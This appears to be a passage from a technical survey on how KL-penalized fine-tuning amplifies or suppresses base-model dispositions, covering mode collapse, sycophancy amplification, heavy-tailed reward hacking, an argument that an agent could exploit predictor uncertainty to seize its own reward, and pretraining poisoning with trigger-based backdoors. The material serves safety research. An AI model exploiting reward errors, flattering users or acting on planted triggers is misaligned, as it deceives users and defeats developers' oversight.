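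*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) concludes that the penalty prevents mode collapse, because no possible response reaches zero probability at the KL optimum. This is compatible with the point above, since a positive probability can still be far too small for anyone ever to see the response. Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, prove the corresponding limit for problem-solving strategies. With a fixed KL or Jensen–Shannon penalty, nearly all the probability falls on a single strategy when the ratio of reward gap to β is large enough.

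When the response with the higher reward is less probable under the base model, β determines which response the optimal policy favors. GX-Chen and colleagues simulated a case like this with two good responses, whose rewards were 0.75 and 1 and whose log probabilities under the base model differed by 1.9. The optimal policy should switch from favoring one to favoring the other at β = 0.25/1.9, or about 0.13. The trained policy switched between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10.

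Their test on a language model fits the theory less well. They asked Qwen2.5-3B for a random choice between 1 and 2 and rewarded either answer equally. In all but one of the ordinary runs, the model ended up always giving the same answer, usually 1, which the base model already favored. The formula predicts that the preference for 1 should persist, but not that 2 should vanish unless it was already very rare.

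One explanation for the excess is that the network cannot represent the ideal target. With a right-or-wrong reward and a very small β, that target is the base model with the wrong answers filtered out. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that when the network cannot represent this target, any advantage in accuracy eventually outweighs any loss of variety as β falls. For example, suppose one attainable model is right 95% of the time at a divergence of 1 nat from the base model, while a narrower one is right 99.9% of the time at 4 nats. The narrower model scores higher whenever β is below about 0.016.

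Others blame the direction of the divergence. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher et al., 2026) attributes the loss of variety to reverse KL, the usual direction, which is "mode-seeking" in that it lets a model concentrate on some of the target's likely regions and neglect others. *The Choice of Divergence* (Li, Zhou et al., 2026) recommends other f-divergences. GX-Chen and colleagues reply that mode-seeking is a property of models too simple to fit the target, and that a flexible model can match a target with many modes under either direction, which implies that the target needs to change.

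Their own correction changes the reward. They choose a threshold for a good response and take the most probable good response, z, as an anchor. Every good response y then receives the reward

r(z) + β [ log π₀(z) − log π₀(y) ].

At the optimum, the added term cancels the base model's preference, so all good responses become equally likely. With the three responses above and a threshold of 0.5, the middle response's reward rises from 0.5 to 1.20, and the shares become 49%, 49% and 1.6%. In the experiment with the two numbers, many runs learned to produce both almost equally often. On open-ended questions, the forward-KL version of the method raised the number of distinct kinds of answer from 3.96 under a standard algorithm to 4.62, but did not improve a measure of variety in meaning. The method carries a risk for alignment because a strange response that the reward model wrongly places above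 the threshold becomes as likely as a sensible one, even if the base model strongly favored the sensible one.

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, attribute mode collapse to how training proceeds when nothing opposes the reward. Outcomes that the model already samples frequently tend to get larger updates, so they pull further ahead. To correct this, they divide each outcome's reward by that outcome's frequency in the batch. Without a penalty, training can then settle at probabilities proportional to the rewards.

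### Minority preferences

On matters of taste, a developer may want a model's answers to vary as people's preferences do. Suppose 70% of people prefer apples to oranges. The standard way of learning a reward from comparisons gives apples a reward that is log(7/3), or about 0.85, higher than that of oranges. The model matches people's preferences if its odds of choosing apples over oranges are also 7 to 3.

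The KL optimum gives those odds only in special cases. If β is 1 and the base model favors apples 80 to 20, the two sets of odds multiply and the fine-tuned model chooses apples 90% of the time. With an evenly divided base model and β = 0.1, it chooses them 99.98% of the time. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, call the extreme case preference collapse, in which the minority view practically disappears even though the reward model represents it accurately. Replacing KL with another f-divergence doesn't solve this, since the optimum still depends on the base model's probabilities.

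Their correction replaces the penalty with a bonus for entropy, a measure of how spread out the model's responses are. Maximizing the average of r − log π gives each response a probability proportional to exp(r), which matches the preferences exactly. But the penalty also kept the text readable by keeping the model close to the base model. Without it, the text from OPT-1.3B, a small open model, became unnatural. Its perplexity, which measures how improbable a text's tokens are on average, rose from about 7 to more than 2,300. Xiao and colleagues therefore used the entropy bonus only for responses to which the reference model gives a reasonably high probability, and kept the KL penalty for the rest.

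With this version and β = 1, the divergence between the model's preferences and the reward model's fell from 2.23 to 1.57 on Llama-2-7B. Average response length also rose from 108 tokens to 254. The measure has a weakness because it compares the probabilities of two particular responses, and longer texts are less probable whatever opinion they express. Xiao and colleagues suspect that length explains why the reference model's preferences look so extreme. Many wordings can express the same opinion, so a fair test would add up their probabilities.

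### Rare errors with enormous rewards

Developers also rely on the KL penalty to limit the effect of errors in the reward. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that the penalty can fail completely at this if the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error above t falls more slowly than any exponential in t.

A KL penalty has a weakness: the divergence needed to make a rare response more common grows only with the logarithm of its rarity. Suppose the chance that the reward overstates a response's value by more than t is 1/t³. An error above 1,000 then has a chance of one in a billion. A policy that raises this chance to one in a thousand gains at least about 1 unit of average reward, at a divergence of only 0.013 nats. Producing errors above a million one time in a million gains at least as much, at a divergence of 0.00003 nats. By going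 further into the tail, a policy can reach any average reward with almost no divergence, while its usual behavior and real usefulness barely change.

The same plan doesn't work when the tail is light. If the chance of an error above t is exp(−t), the plan takes almost a full nat at t = 1,000, and raising t further doesn't reduce that. Kwa and colleagues prove that if true usefulness has no upper limit, and the errors are light-tailed and independent of it, lowering β raises usefulness without limit. They doubt that independence holds in practice, since a response can score too highly because of a feature people dislike.

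To see which case applies, they examined two open reward models. The scores of 16,000 responses from Llama 7B-chat looked light-tailed. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores, but the best one was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would require more than 13 nats and raise average reward by less than 0.03. They therefore found no sign of the catastrophic case in these reward models, although a stronger search might find higher scores.

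A bounded reward, such as the right-or-wrong rewards used in math training, rules out the problem. Bounding is a drawback when extreme outcomes matter. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, which would ignore the difference between a large loss and a ruinous one if its reward were clipped. A chi-square cost also guards against the problem whenever the reward has a finite variance, because the gain in average reward cannot exceed the square root of twice the cost times the variance. In the first example above, the policy's chi-square cost would be about 500. But the same steep cost would also stop a developer from making a rare good behavior common.

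### A default that is unsure of itself

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, find a weakness that remains even with a bounded reward. The default is a base model that only predicts what people would do, so a policy can stay close to the model without staying close to people. If people never take some action but the model gives it a probability of one in a thousand, a policy that matches the model has zero divergence from it and infinite divergence from people.

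The gap matters most in unfamiliar situations. Cohen and colleagues study an ideal Bayesian predictor that considers every computable hypothesis about how people behave and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. One hypothesis is that people will behave as they always have. Another is that they will do so until some unprecedented event, and then do whatever maximizes a certain reward. No past data can distinguish the two. The second program is longer only by the code needed to describe the event, the reward and a few other details, so the predictor must give it some weight.

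An agent trained for that reward can wait for the event and then act on the second hypothesis. Its total lifetime divergence from the predictor is at most roughly the extra length of the program. If that length is 100 bits, the limit is about 69 nats, and at β = 0.001 the control cost is at most about 0.07 units of reward. This penalty would not deter an agent that could earn far more by seizing control of its own reward.

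More training data helps very slowly. As more events become familiar, the simplest event that has not yet occurred takes longer to describe, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the length of this description grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Other distances can be worse, since a limit on total variation would let a policy move a fixed amount of probability to a disastrous action even if the default imitated people perfectly.

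This applies to real models only to the extent that they resemble the ideal predictor. Cohen and colleagues tested Mixtral-8x7B, an open base model, and found that it tended not to assign very low probability to simple behaviors. An agent trained with a penalty for departing from the base model exploited this, with bad but not catastrophic results. They acknowledge that the experiment doesn't confirm every step of the theory, including the claim that policies with nearly maximal reward are simple.

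They propose fixing this with a different default, an imitator that asks a person for help when it is uncertain what the person would do. They summarize the change as replacing "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do". In theory, an agent kept close to this imitator could not exploit the predictor's uncertainty. But the ideal version cannot be computed, and when they wrote, nobody had an approximation good enough to test.

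## Predicting whether a disposition will grow or shrink

After choosing β and a control cost, a developer can use a batch of scored samples to estimate how common each disposition will be at the optimum.

### From scored samples to a predicted rate

Let g(y) measure the behavior of interest in a response y. It can be a label, such as 1 for a reply that endorses a user's false belief and 0 for a reply that corrects it, or a grade between 0 and 1. The developer samples responses to a prompt from the reference model, applies g to each, scores each with the reward that training will use, and gives each a weight w = exp(r/β). The predicted rate is the weighted average

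Σ g(yᵢ) wᵢ / Σ wᵢ.

The prediction comes from applying exponential reweighting to a sample. Adding a constant to every reward multiplies all the weights by the same factor, so the prediction doesn't change. But the developer has to use the same reward scale and β as the training run.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, used the same reweighting to work out what makes a behavior grow. Sycophancy is the tendency to endorse a user's belief even when it is false. (Their β is the inverse of the one used here.) Write E₀ for an average over the base model's responses, so that Z = E₀[w] and the rate at the optimum is E₀[gw]/Z. Subtracting the base rate gives

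E₀[gw]/Z − E₀[g] = ( E₀[gw] − E₀[g] E₀[w] ) / Z = Cov₀(g, w) / Z.

The change in a behavior is therefore its covariance with exp(r/β) among the base model's own responses, divided by the normalizer. The behavior grows exactly when that covariance is positive, even if nobody intended to reward it. For example, flattery of the user will grow if flattering replies tend to score well for other reasons.

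### Two kinds of response

For a yes-or-no behavior, let p be its base share, m₁ the average weight of the responses that show it, and m₀ the average weight of the rest. The identity becomes

change = p(1−p) (m₁ − m₀) / Z, with Z = p m₁ + (1−p) m₀.

Suppose a base model agrees with a false belief 20% of the time, agreement gets a reward of 0.6, correction gets 0.4, and β = 0.1. The weights are exp(6) ≈ 403.4 and exp(4) ≈ 54.6, and Z is 124.4. Agreement rises by 0.16 × 348.8 / 124.4 ≈ 0.45, from 20% to 65%.

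The odds rule gives the same answer here because the rewards are constant within each kind. When they vary, the odds change by the factor m₁/m₀, which is how we got 8.2 in the earlier refusal example.

The factor p(1−p) is the variance of the behavior under the base model, and it is small when the model nearly always or nearly never shows the behavior. With the same rewards and β, agreement that starts at 1% in the base model rises only to 7%, and agreement that starts at 99% rises to 99.9%. Shapira and colleagues point out that training has little agreement to amplify when a model is confident in its own knowledge regardless of what the user believes.

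The developer therefore has to predict the change for each prompt and then average the results. An overall agreement rate of 20% could mean that the model agrees a fifth of the time on every prompt, in which case training raises the rate to 65%. It could also mean that the model always agrees on a fifth of the prompts and never on the rest, in which case the rate stays at 20% because the factor is zero on every prompt.

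### When stronger training reverses the change

If β is large compared with the spread of rewards, exp(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β, and the identity simplifies to

change ≈ Cov₀(g, r) / β = p(1−p) × (gap in average reward) / β.

This weak-training approximation requires only average rewards. In the example above, it gives 0.2 + 0.16 × 0.2 / 0.1, or 52%, while the full calculation gives 65%. At β = 1 the two nearly agree, with 23.2% from the approximation and 23.4% from the full calculation, but at β = 0.02 the approximation gives 180%, which is impossible.

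It can also get the direction wrong. Keep the base share at 20% and the reward for corrections at 0.4, but let 95% of the agreeing answers earn 0.2 and the other 5% earn 1.0. Agreement now earns 0.24 on average, well below correction, so the approximation predicts a decline at every β:

| β | Weak-training approximation | Exact prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.4% | 17.8% |
| 0.4 | 13.6% | 16.7% |
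| 0.2 | 7.2% | 25.3% |
| 0.1 | −5.6% | 83.5% |

As β falls, agreement first declines, but below about 0.245 it is more common than in the base model. Shapira and colleagues prove that the derivative of a behavior's frequency with respect to 1/β equals the behavior's covariance with reward under the reweighted model at that β. In this example, reweighting favors high-scoring agreeing answers over low-scoring ones. Once the high-scoring answers make up a quarter of all agreeing answers, agreement and correction have the same average reward, and agreement becomes more common as β falls further.

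The high-scoring agreeing answers rise from 1% of the base model's replies to 83% of the optimum's at β = 0.1. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) calls this tail reweighting and warns that people easily mistake it for a new ability. It suggests checking whether the base model already produces the behavior when sampled many more times.

Best-of-N selection, a common alternative to training, follows a similar rule. The system draws N responses from the base model and returns the one with the highest reward. Let U(y) be the share of the base model's responses that score no higher than y. If there are no ties, y beats the other N−1 draws with probability U(y)^(N−1), and any of the N draws could be the winner, so selection multiplies the probability of y by N U(y)^(N−1). These weights already average 1, and the change in a behavior is

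N Cov₀( g, U^(N−1) ).

Best-of-N uses only the ranking of the responses, so stretching the rewards has no effect. In the example with two kinds of agreeing answer, best-of-3 reduces agreement to 3.7%, because three draws are unlikely to include a high-scoring agreeing answer. Agreement is back above its base share at N = 23 and reaches 63% at N = 100. It falls and then rises, as it does under the KL optimum, but the dip is far deeper, so best-of-N is a poor guide to how much training will change a disposition.

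### How often the reward favors agreement

Developers usually learn the reward from people's comparisons, assuming that the log-odds of preferring one response to another equal the difference in their rewards. Shapira and colleagues show that, under this assumption, the average reward gap between agreement and correction equals the average log-odds of raters preferring agreement. This average can be negative even when raters prefer agreement in most comparisons. Suppose 90% of agreeing answers beat corrections 60% of the time, and the other 10% win only 1% of the time. Raters then choose agreement in 54% of comparisons, but the average log-odds are −0.09, so agreement gets a slightly lower average reward than correction.

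Raters might favor agreement because it seems more supportive, or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this bias is worse when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, but they did not test this.

They measured how often reward models favor agreement. They took factual questions from an existing sycophancy test and added either a hesitant wrong guess from the user or a challenge such as "Are you sure?" after the model's first answer. For each prompt they generated 128 responses, 64 under an instruction to support the user's view and 64 under an instruction to put accuracy first. Three open reward models, with roughly 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, scored the responses. Agreement had the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of prompts. This share was similar across the three models and slightly higher for the "Are you sure?" challenges.

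The balanced design ensures enough responses of each kind, but it discards the base share p, so we can't calculate a predicted rate from these data alone. The two instructions may also produce different styles. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that some of the gap could reflect a preference for an encouraging tone, and they did not control for length or sentiment.

To test the predicted direction, they divided the prompts by the sign of the gap and applied best-of-N to a different model. Sycophancy rose with N on the prompts where the reward favored agreement and fell on the others. That model was also more sycophantic after training with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, than before. Neither result tests the predicted size of the change. They did not compare a rate computed from the formula with the rate after actual reinforcement learning.

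### Forecasts from real training runs

The company Reflection has come closer to such a test while training its open-weight model Beam. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes forecasts made from the checkpoint at which reinforcement learning began. In the algorithm the company used, the model writes several replies to each prompt, and training reinforces those that score above the group's average. A behavior gets reinforced only when it appears, so its growth depends on how common it already is. If p is its current share and a is its reward advantage, measured in standard deviations of the group's scores, its log-odds L change at the rate

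dL/dt ≈ c a p(1−p),

where c is a constant of the training recipe.

This equation describes the path of training, whereas the covariance identity describes the optimum, and the two treat rare behaviors differently. At the KL optimum, a behavior that starts at 1% needs a reward gap about 3.3 times as large as one that starts at 20% if both are to reach half of all replies. In Reflection's equation, with equal and constant advantages, the rarer behavior takes about 17 times as many steps. A run that stops early could therefore leave a rare behavior much closer to its starting rate than the optimum would. (A later section covers other reasons why training misses the optimum.)

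Reflection fitted the constant on one completed run and measured the other quantities from a few dozen groups of scored replies before training. A companion equation, in which reward rises in proportion to the spread of scores within a group, predicted reward gains across 318 runs with a correlation of 0.79, compared with 0.46 for a simpler forecast based on the best score the model could reach in several attempts. The behavior equation also correctly predicted whether a misbehavior would grow or shrink under different reward functions. Reflection used these forecasts to adjust its rewards and filters to discourage habits such as unnecessary formatting.

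This is better evidence about size than the best-of-N test, but the 318 runs measured gains in reward, not the rates of particular dispositions. A correlation of 0.79 also leaves more than a third of the variation unexplained, and it would be just as high if every forecast were too large by a factor of two.

### The smallest correction that stops the growth

If the prediction is that agreement will grow, a developer can subtract a penalty λ from the reward of every reply that endorses a false belief. Shapira and colleagues looked for the model closest in KL divergence to the ordinary optimum among all those that agree no more often than the base model. Training with this penalty produces it:

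λ = β log(m₁/m₀) if that is positive, and 0 otherwise.

In the first example, λ is 0.2, which exactly cancels the reward gap. In the example with two kinds of agreeing answer, λ is 0 at β = 1, because agreement is already declining. At β = 0.1, λ is 0.30. Agreement already earns 0.16 less than correction on average, so a developer who looked only at average rewards would wrongly conclude that no penalty was needed.

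The correction restores the base model's rate of agreement but not its mix of agreeing answers. The same penalty applies to every agreeing answer, so their odds relative to each other stay as they were at the uncorrected optimum. In the second example at β = 0.1, agreement returns to 20% of replies, but more than 99% of the agreeing answers are now the high-scoring kind. That kind rises from 1% of all replies in the base model to almost 20%. If these answers score well because they flatter especially convincingly, the corrected model is worse than the base model even though its measured rate of agreement is the same.

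The base rate may also be too high. To reduce agreement further, the developer can increase λ by the reward gap that the odds rule requires. In the first example, reducing agreement to 1% takes another 0.32, for a total penalty of 0.52.

Either version requires a way to detect agreement during training. Shapira and colleagues warn that a model can learn to exploit the detector's mistakes, for instance by endorsing a belief through selective framing. They also suggest using a single penalty for all prompts, since a separate one for each would take too many resources and might not carry over to new prompts. They did not train a model with their correction, but they cite work by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting an agreement signal from the reward reduced sycophancy under best-of-N sampling.

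### When raters prefer familiar text

Responses with equal rewards keep their relative odds, but equally good responses may not get equal rewards. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that raters systematically prefer familiar text, which they call typicality bias. They use the base model's log probability as the measure of familiarity and write the learned reward as

r(y) = r_true(y) + α log π₀(y),

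where r_true is the response's real usefulness and α is the strength of the bias. Since exp(α log π₀/β) is π₀ raised to the power α/β, the optimum becomes

π∗(y) ∝ π₀(y)^(1+α/β) exp( r_true(y)/β ).

The bias raises the base distribution to a power greater than 1, which makes common responses more common and rare ones rarer. If α equals β, the power is 2, and two equally useful answers with base odds of 3 to 2 end at 9 to 4.

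The power applies to each response separately, so predicting whether a disposition will grow requires knowing how its probability is divided among responses, as well as its total. Suppose a base model refuses a request 20% of the time, always in the same words, and otherwise complies in 80 different ways, each with a probability of 1%. Suppose also that all the replies are equally useful. With a power of 2, the refusal has a weight of 0.04 and the other 80 replies have a combined weight of 0.008, so refusals rise from 20% to 83%. A disposition expressed in one stock phrase therefore has an advantage over one expressed in many ways.

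To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of responses that people had rated equally correct in a public dataset. They tested whether the response to which a base model assigned a higher probability was also rated more helpful. *Verbalized Sampling* reports α as 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of about 0.07. Going from one standard deviation below average familiarity to one above raised a response's chance of being rated more helpful by 17 to 19 percentage points.

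These values can't be used directly in the formula, which uses the log probability of the whole response, because the researchers fitted them to the average log probability per token. For responses of T tokens, the power is 1 + α/(βT). At β = 0.1 and α = 0.57, the power is 6.7 for a one-token answer but only 1.06 for an answer of 100 tokens. Matching responses on correctness also doesn't control for other qualities, such as clarity, so some of the estimated bias may be a reasonable preference for better writing.

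Fine-tuning also does not make every model less varied. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that outputs can be more or less diverse than the target, depending on the model and the dataset.

A developer who predicts from scored samples doesn't need to correct separately for typicality bias, because the reward model's scores already include it. The bias matters when a developer reasons without scores and assumes that equally good responses will keep the same relative odds as in the base model.

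### Why rare modes are hard to predict

The prediction is less reliable when it depends on rare responses. In the first example, a sample of 128 responses predicts the 65% with a standard error of about five percentage points. In the second example at β = 0.1, the result depends on the high-scoring agreeing answers, and a sample of 128 contains only 1.3 of them on average. The true figure is 84%. A sample with one of these answers gives a prediction of about 80%, and a sample with two gives about 89%, but more than a quarter of samples contain none and give about 3%.

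Statisticians call this kind of reweighting importance sampling, and they monitor it with the effective sample size,

(Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ².

The effective sample size equals the actual sample size when all the weights are equal and approaches 1 when a single weight dominates. *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) approximates it as n/ρ, where n is the actual sample size and ρ = E₀[w²]/E₀[w]² is the mean squared weight divided by the square of the mean weight. In the first example, ρ is 2.3, so 128 responses have an effective size of about 57. In the second, ρ is 69, so the effective size is about two.

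A high effective sample size does not show that the prediction is accurate, although a low one is a useful warning. In the second example, a sample of 128 may contain no high-scoring agreeing answers. The remaining weights are then fairly even, so the effective size is at its best, about 110, when the prediction is most wrong.

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, prove that accurate reweighting takes about exp(KL) samples, where KL is the divergence of the target from the sampling distribution. Here the target is the optimum, and each additional nat of divergence multiplies the required sample by about 2.7. This threshold gives only the order of magnitude. In the second example the divergence is 3.4 nats and the threshold is about 30, yet a sample of 30 would miss the decisive answers 74% of the time. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) explains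 that the KL divergence averages the logarithm of the weights, which dampens the influence of rare, large weights.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) describes a better way to estimate how rare a behavior is, by extrapolating from the most extreme results in an evaluation. With 100 to 1,000 test queries, the method could forecast how often later queries would have more than a given chance of eliciting a harmful output, even when no test query exceeded that chance. The forecasts depended on the assumed shape of the tail, and assuming a log-normal shape led to extreme underestimates.

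*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) studies events with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, where plain sampling is infeasible. One existing method searches for inputs that trigger the event, but it often finds none and returns an estimate of zero. The paper's method breaks the event into a chain of more common steps and multiplies their conditional probabilities, working with the model's internal activations instead of its text. It often beat the strongest alternative when overestimates and underestimates counted as about equally bad. When underestimates counted as much worse, a method that tends to overestimate did better. These tests estimated how often random inputs make a given token the top choice of a transformer with one to four layers, which is simpler than estimating how often a large model shows a disposition.

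Neither approach estimates the reward of unseen responses, which developers also need to predict the effect of fine-tuning. If the reward has a known maximum, a developer can at least calculate the worst case. When n samples contain no example of a mode, its base share is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Suppose the unseen mode could earn as much as 1, everything else earns 0.4, and β is 0.1. If the mode is absent from 128 samples, its base share could still be as high as 2.3%, and training could raise that to 91%. To be confident that the mode will stay below 1% at the optimum, the developer would need about 120,000 samples without an example of it. At β = 0.05, the number is about 48 million.

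## Comparing the prediction with what has survived

A full test of the formula would compare the rate it predicts from scored samples with the rate after training. Published studies rarely report the rewards needed for that prediction, but several report how common a disposition was before and after fine-tuning, which is enough to check some of the formula's simpler predictions.

### The same post-training for different defaults

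The most useful experiment is by Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters that differed only in their training text about AI. They trained each model on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of higher-quality text in a stage called midtraining. One model received this text unfiltered. For another, the researchers used a blocklist to remove most discussion of AI, discarding about 9% of the pretraining text. Two more models received the unfiltered text plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of the total. In one model's documents, AI systems facing high-stakes choices behaved badly, and in the other's they behaved well.

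The researchers then asked each model 4,174 questions, each with one aligned and one misaligned answer. In one question, the model is designing its successor and must choose whether to give it the developers' goals or its own. Of the questions, 2,671 came from articles and similar sources, and the synthetic documents covered their scenarios. The other 1,503 came from textbooks, and no synthetic documents covered them.

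All the models then went through the same two stages of post-training. They first learned to imitate example responses from 2.15 million conversations (supervised fine-tuning), then learned from pairs of preferred and rejected responses (direct preference optimization, or DPO). In theory, DPO has the same optimum as training on a reward with a penalty for KL divergence from the supervised checkpoint.

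The simplest prediction assumes that post-training puts misaligned answers at the same disadvantage in every model. Under the odds rule, post-training then multiplies the odds of a misaligned answer by the same factor in each model, so the log-odds should all shift by the same amount.

The prompts must match for this comparison to be fair. The base models' prompt told them that they were an AI, and the closest condition after post-training is the system prompt "You are an AI assistant." The paper's main text instead highlights a prompt that also calls the assistant helpful, honest and harmless. Using those figures would make the unfiltered model's shift three times as large, because it would combine the effect of the prompt with the effect of training. With the closest prompts, the results on the article questions are:

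| Pretraining text | Misaligned answers, base model | After post-training | Shift in log-odds | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 44.7% | 41.0% | −0.15 | 0.86 |
| AI discussion filtered out | 30.9% | 31.4% | +0.02 | 1.02 |
| Misaligned examples added | 50.8% | 26.8% | −1.04 | 0.35 |
| Aligned examples added | 9.2% | 12.4% | +0.33 | 1.40 |

Three of the four models changed little. The safety examples in post-training mostly concerned misuse, such as dangerous requests and toxic language, so they did little to change the models' answers about deception or seeking power. Tice and colleagues attribute the slight rise in the model with aligned examples to this mismatch.

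The result for the model with added misaligned examples contradicts the prediction. This model started above the unfiltered model but ended well below it, at 26.8%. If its log-odds had shifted as much as the unfiltered model's, it would have ended at 47%. Differences in prompt wording can't explain the gap, because the standard errors across wordings are at most about two percentage points. Chance differences between training runs might explain it, because the researchers trained each model only once.

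The problem is clearer on the textbook questions. The unfiltered model and the model with misaligned examples started at almost the same rate, 39.6% and 40.1%. After identical post-training, the first was at 38.8% and the second at 19.1%.

### Why equal base rates could lead to different results

One possible explanation is that the averages hide differences between questions, as in the earlier sycophancy example. Multiplying the odds by 0.35 would take a model that gives the misaligned answer 40% of the time on every question down to 19%, but it would not change a model that always gives it on 40% of the questions and never on the rest. The unfiltered model may resemble the second, because it had the strongest tendency to choose an answer by its position in the list. A model that always picks the first option scores 50% when the researchers average over both orders, even though its probability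 of giving the misaligned answer is 0 or 1 in each order. The researchers have released the models, so anyone could test this explanation by computing each model's probabilities question by question.

The reward gap may also have differed between the models, since two models can choose the same misaligned action for different reasons or describe it in different words. If the synthetic documents taught one model to misbehave more blatantly, preference training may have penalized its behavior more. The gap divided by β would have to be about 0.9 larger than in the unfiltered model. Scoring both base models' written answers with the same reward model would show whether the gap differed.

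A third possibility is that the models had learned different internal representations, which the formula ignores because it treats each prompt separately. A model that has read many descriptions of AI misconduct may represent deception and toxic language as related kinds of bad behavior, so training against one would also reduce the other. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) offers some indirect support. It varied the share of misaligned examples in a synthetic pretraining dataset, then fine-tuned the models to misbehave in one narrow area. On the hardest task, misalignment in other areas rose from about 7% to 15% as the pretraining share rose from 32.5% to 100%. On the easiest task, it stayed between 15% and 18%. Pretraining can therefore affect how far the effects of fine-tuning spread, although this study looked at the spread of bad behavior rather than good.

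Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behavior makes it easier for post-training to target, an idea that a later section takes up. But two of their other models saw the misaligned examples only late in training, and their log-odds shifted by similar amounts:

| When the model saw misaligned examples | Base model | After post-training | Shift in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throughout | 50.8% | 26.8% | −1.04 |
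| Midtraining only | 67.2% | 46.8% | −0.85 |
| A short final stage | 73.5% | 47.5% | −1.12 |

Post-training changed the models with late exposure about as much as it changed the unfiltered model, but they started much higher and so ended above the unfiltered model's 41.0%. The prediction of equal shifts is roughly right for these three models.

The prediction fails among the models trained on aligned examples. The base model that saw these examples in a short final stage gave misaligned answers 0.9% of the time, but the rate rose to 14.4% after post-training. The model that saw them throughout training started higher, at 9.2%, but ended lower, at 12.4%.

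The paper's appendix covers eleven models, including some that combined filtering with aligned examples. Across these models, the log-odds before and after post-training correlate at 0.88, so the base rate is a good guide to which models will be more misaligned. But a difference of 1 in the base models' log-odds corresponds to a difference of only about 0.33 after post-training, whereas equal shifts would have kept it at 1. Supervised fine-tuning may be responsible, because imitating the same conversations pulls different models toward the same behavior. The odds rule describes only the DPO stage, and the paper gives no misalignment rates for the checkpoints between the two stages.

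### Behaviors planted during pretraining

Researchers who poison a model's training data know exactly what behavior they have planted, because they add the examples that teach it. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) pretrained models with 0.6 to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. They planted four behaviors in separate models, using 0.1% of the pretraining data for each. Three depended on a trigger phrase in the prompt, which was meant to make the model produce gibberish, repeat its prompt (which could leak private instructions) or comply with a harmful request. The fourth needed no trigger. The model was meant to favor one product over a competitor or state a false fact, such as that California is larger than Texas.

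The researchers then trained the models to be helpful and harmless, using supervised fine-tuning and DPO. Three of the four behaviors persisted, but compliance with harmful requests did not measurably persist. Some models produced gibberish on up to 100% of prompts with the trigger, but without it their text was indistinguishable from that of unpoisoned models. Under a handwritten attack, poisoned models with more than 1 billion parameters leaked more of their prompts than unpoisoned models did. The models with planted beliefs still favored the planted answers.

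This pattern fits the formula. Ordinary post-training data don't contain the trigger or comparisons of the chosen products, so training didn't directly reward changing those responses. The data do contain many harmful requests, and training rewarded safe replies to them. The planted gibberish persisted even when it made up only 0.001% of the pretraining data, which suggests that a behavior can be very rare in that data and still dominate the model's default after a particular prompt.

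However, the evidence concerns only the direction of the shift. We can't calculate its size in log-odds because Zhang and colleagues counted a behavior as persistent if it had any measurable effect after post-training, and they did not systematically measure how common the behaviors were beforehand. The harmful-compliance result is also ambiguous. When given the trigger, those models often produced incoherent text, so they may never have learned to comply properly.

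Two later studies planted behaviors during fine-tuning and then applied DPO. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) poisoned 2% of the refusal examples, and the model then complied with more than 90% of harmful requests that contained a trigger. DPO on clean harmlessness data switched this behavior off, even though the poisoned model was the reference model. *Thought-Transfer* (2026) instead used 10,000 preference examples about mathematics for DPO. The planted behavior weakened but still succeeded more than half the time, and the model's benchmark scores fell.

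These results fit the idea that preference training changes a behavior more when the data bear on it. They also show that the formula can't predict how far a change will spread to prompts that training does not cover. The clean preference data contained no triggers, yet training changed how the model responded to them. Training also may not have removed a behavior even if its trigger no longer produces it.

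### Do biases come from pretraining or fine-tuning?

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, asked whether a model's cognitive biases depend more on its pretraining or on its fine-tuning data. They fine-tuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two instruction datasets, Tulu-2 and Flan, using three random seeds per combination, which gave twelve fine-tuned models.

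They tested each model for 32 biases by comparing its answers to a neutral question with its answers to a version designed to trigger the bias. For example, in the neutral version they asked how much of a budget to allocate, and in the other they first asked whether the model intended to allocate more than 74%. The difference gives a score from −1 to 1, where a positive score means the model shows the expected bias.

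The researchers then checked whether the models' bias patterns were more alike when they shared a pretrained model or when they shared a dataset. They used the silhouette score, which is close to 1 when groups are compact and well separated and close to 0 when they overlap. Grouping by pretrained model gave a score of 0.104, compared with 0.028 for grouping by dataset and 0.014 for random groups. A second experiment, using versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had fine-tuned, showed the same pattern.

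Pretraining therefore mattered more than the choice between these datasets, but a score of 0.104 means the groups still overlapped heavily. The two main models also differ in size and architecture, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the pretraining text.

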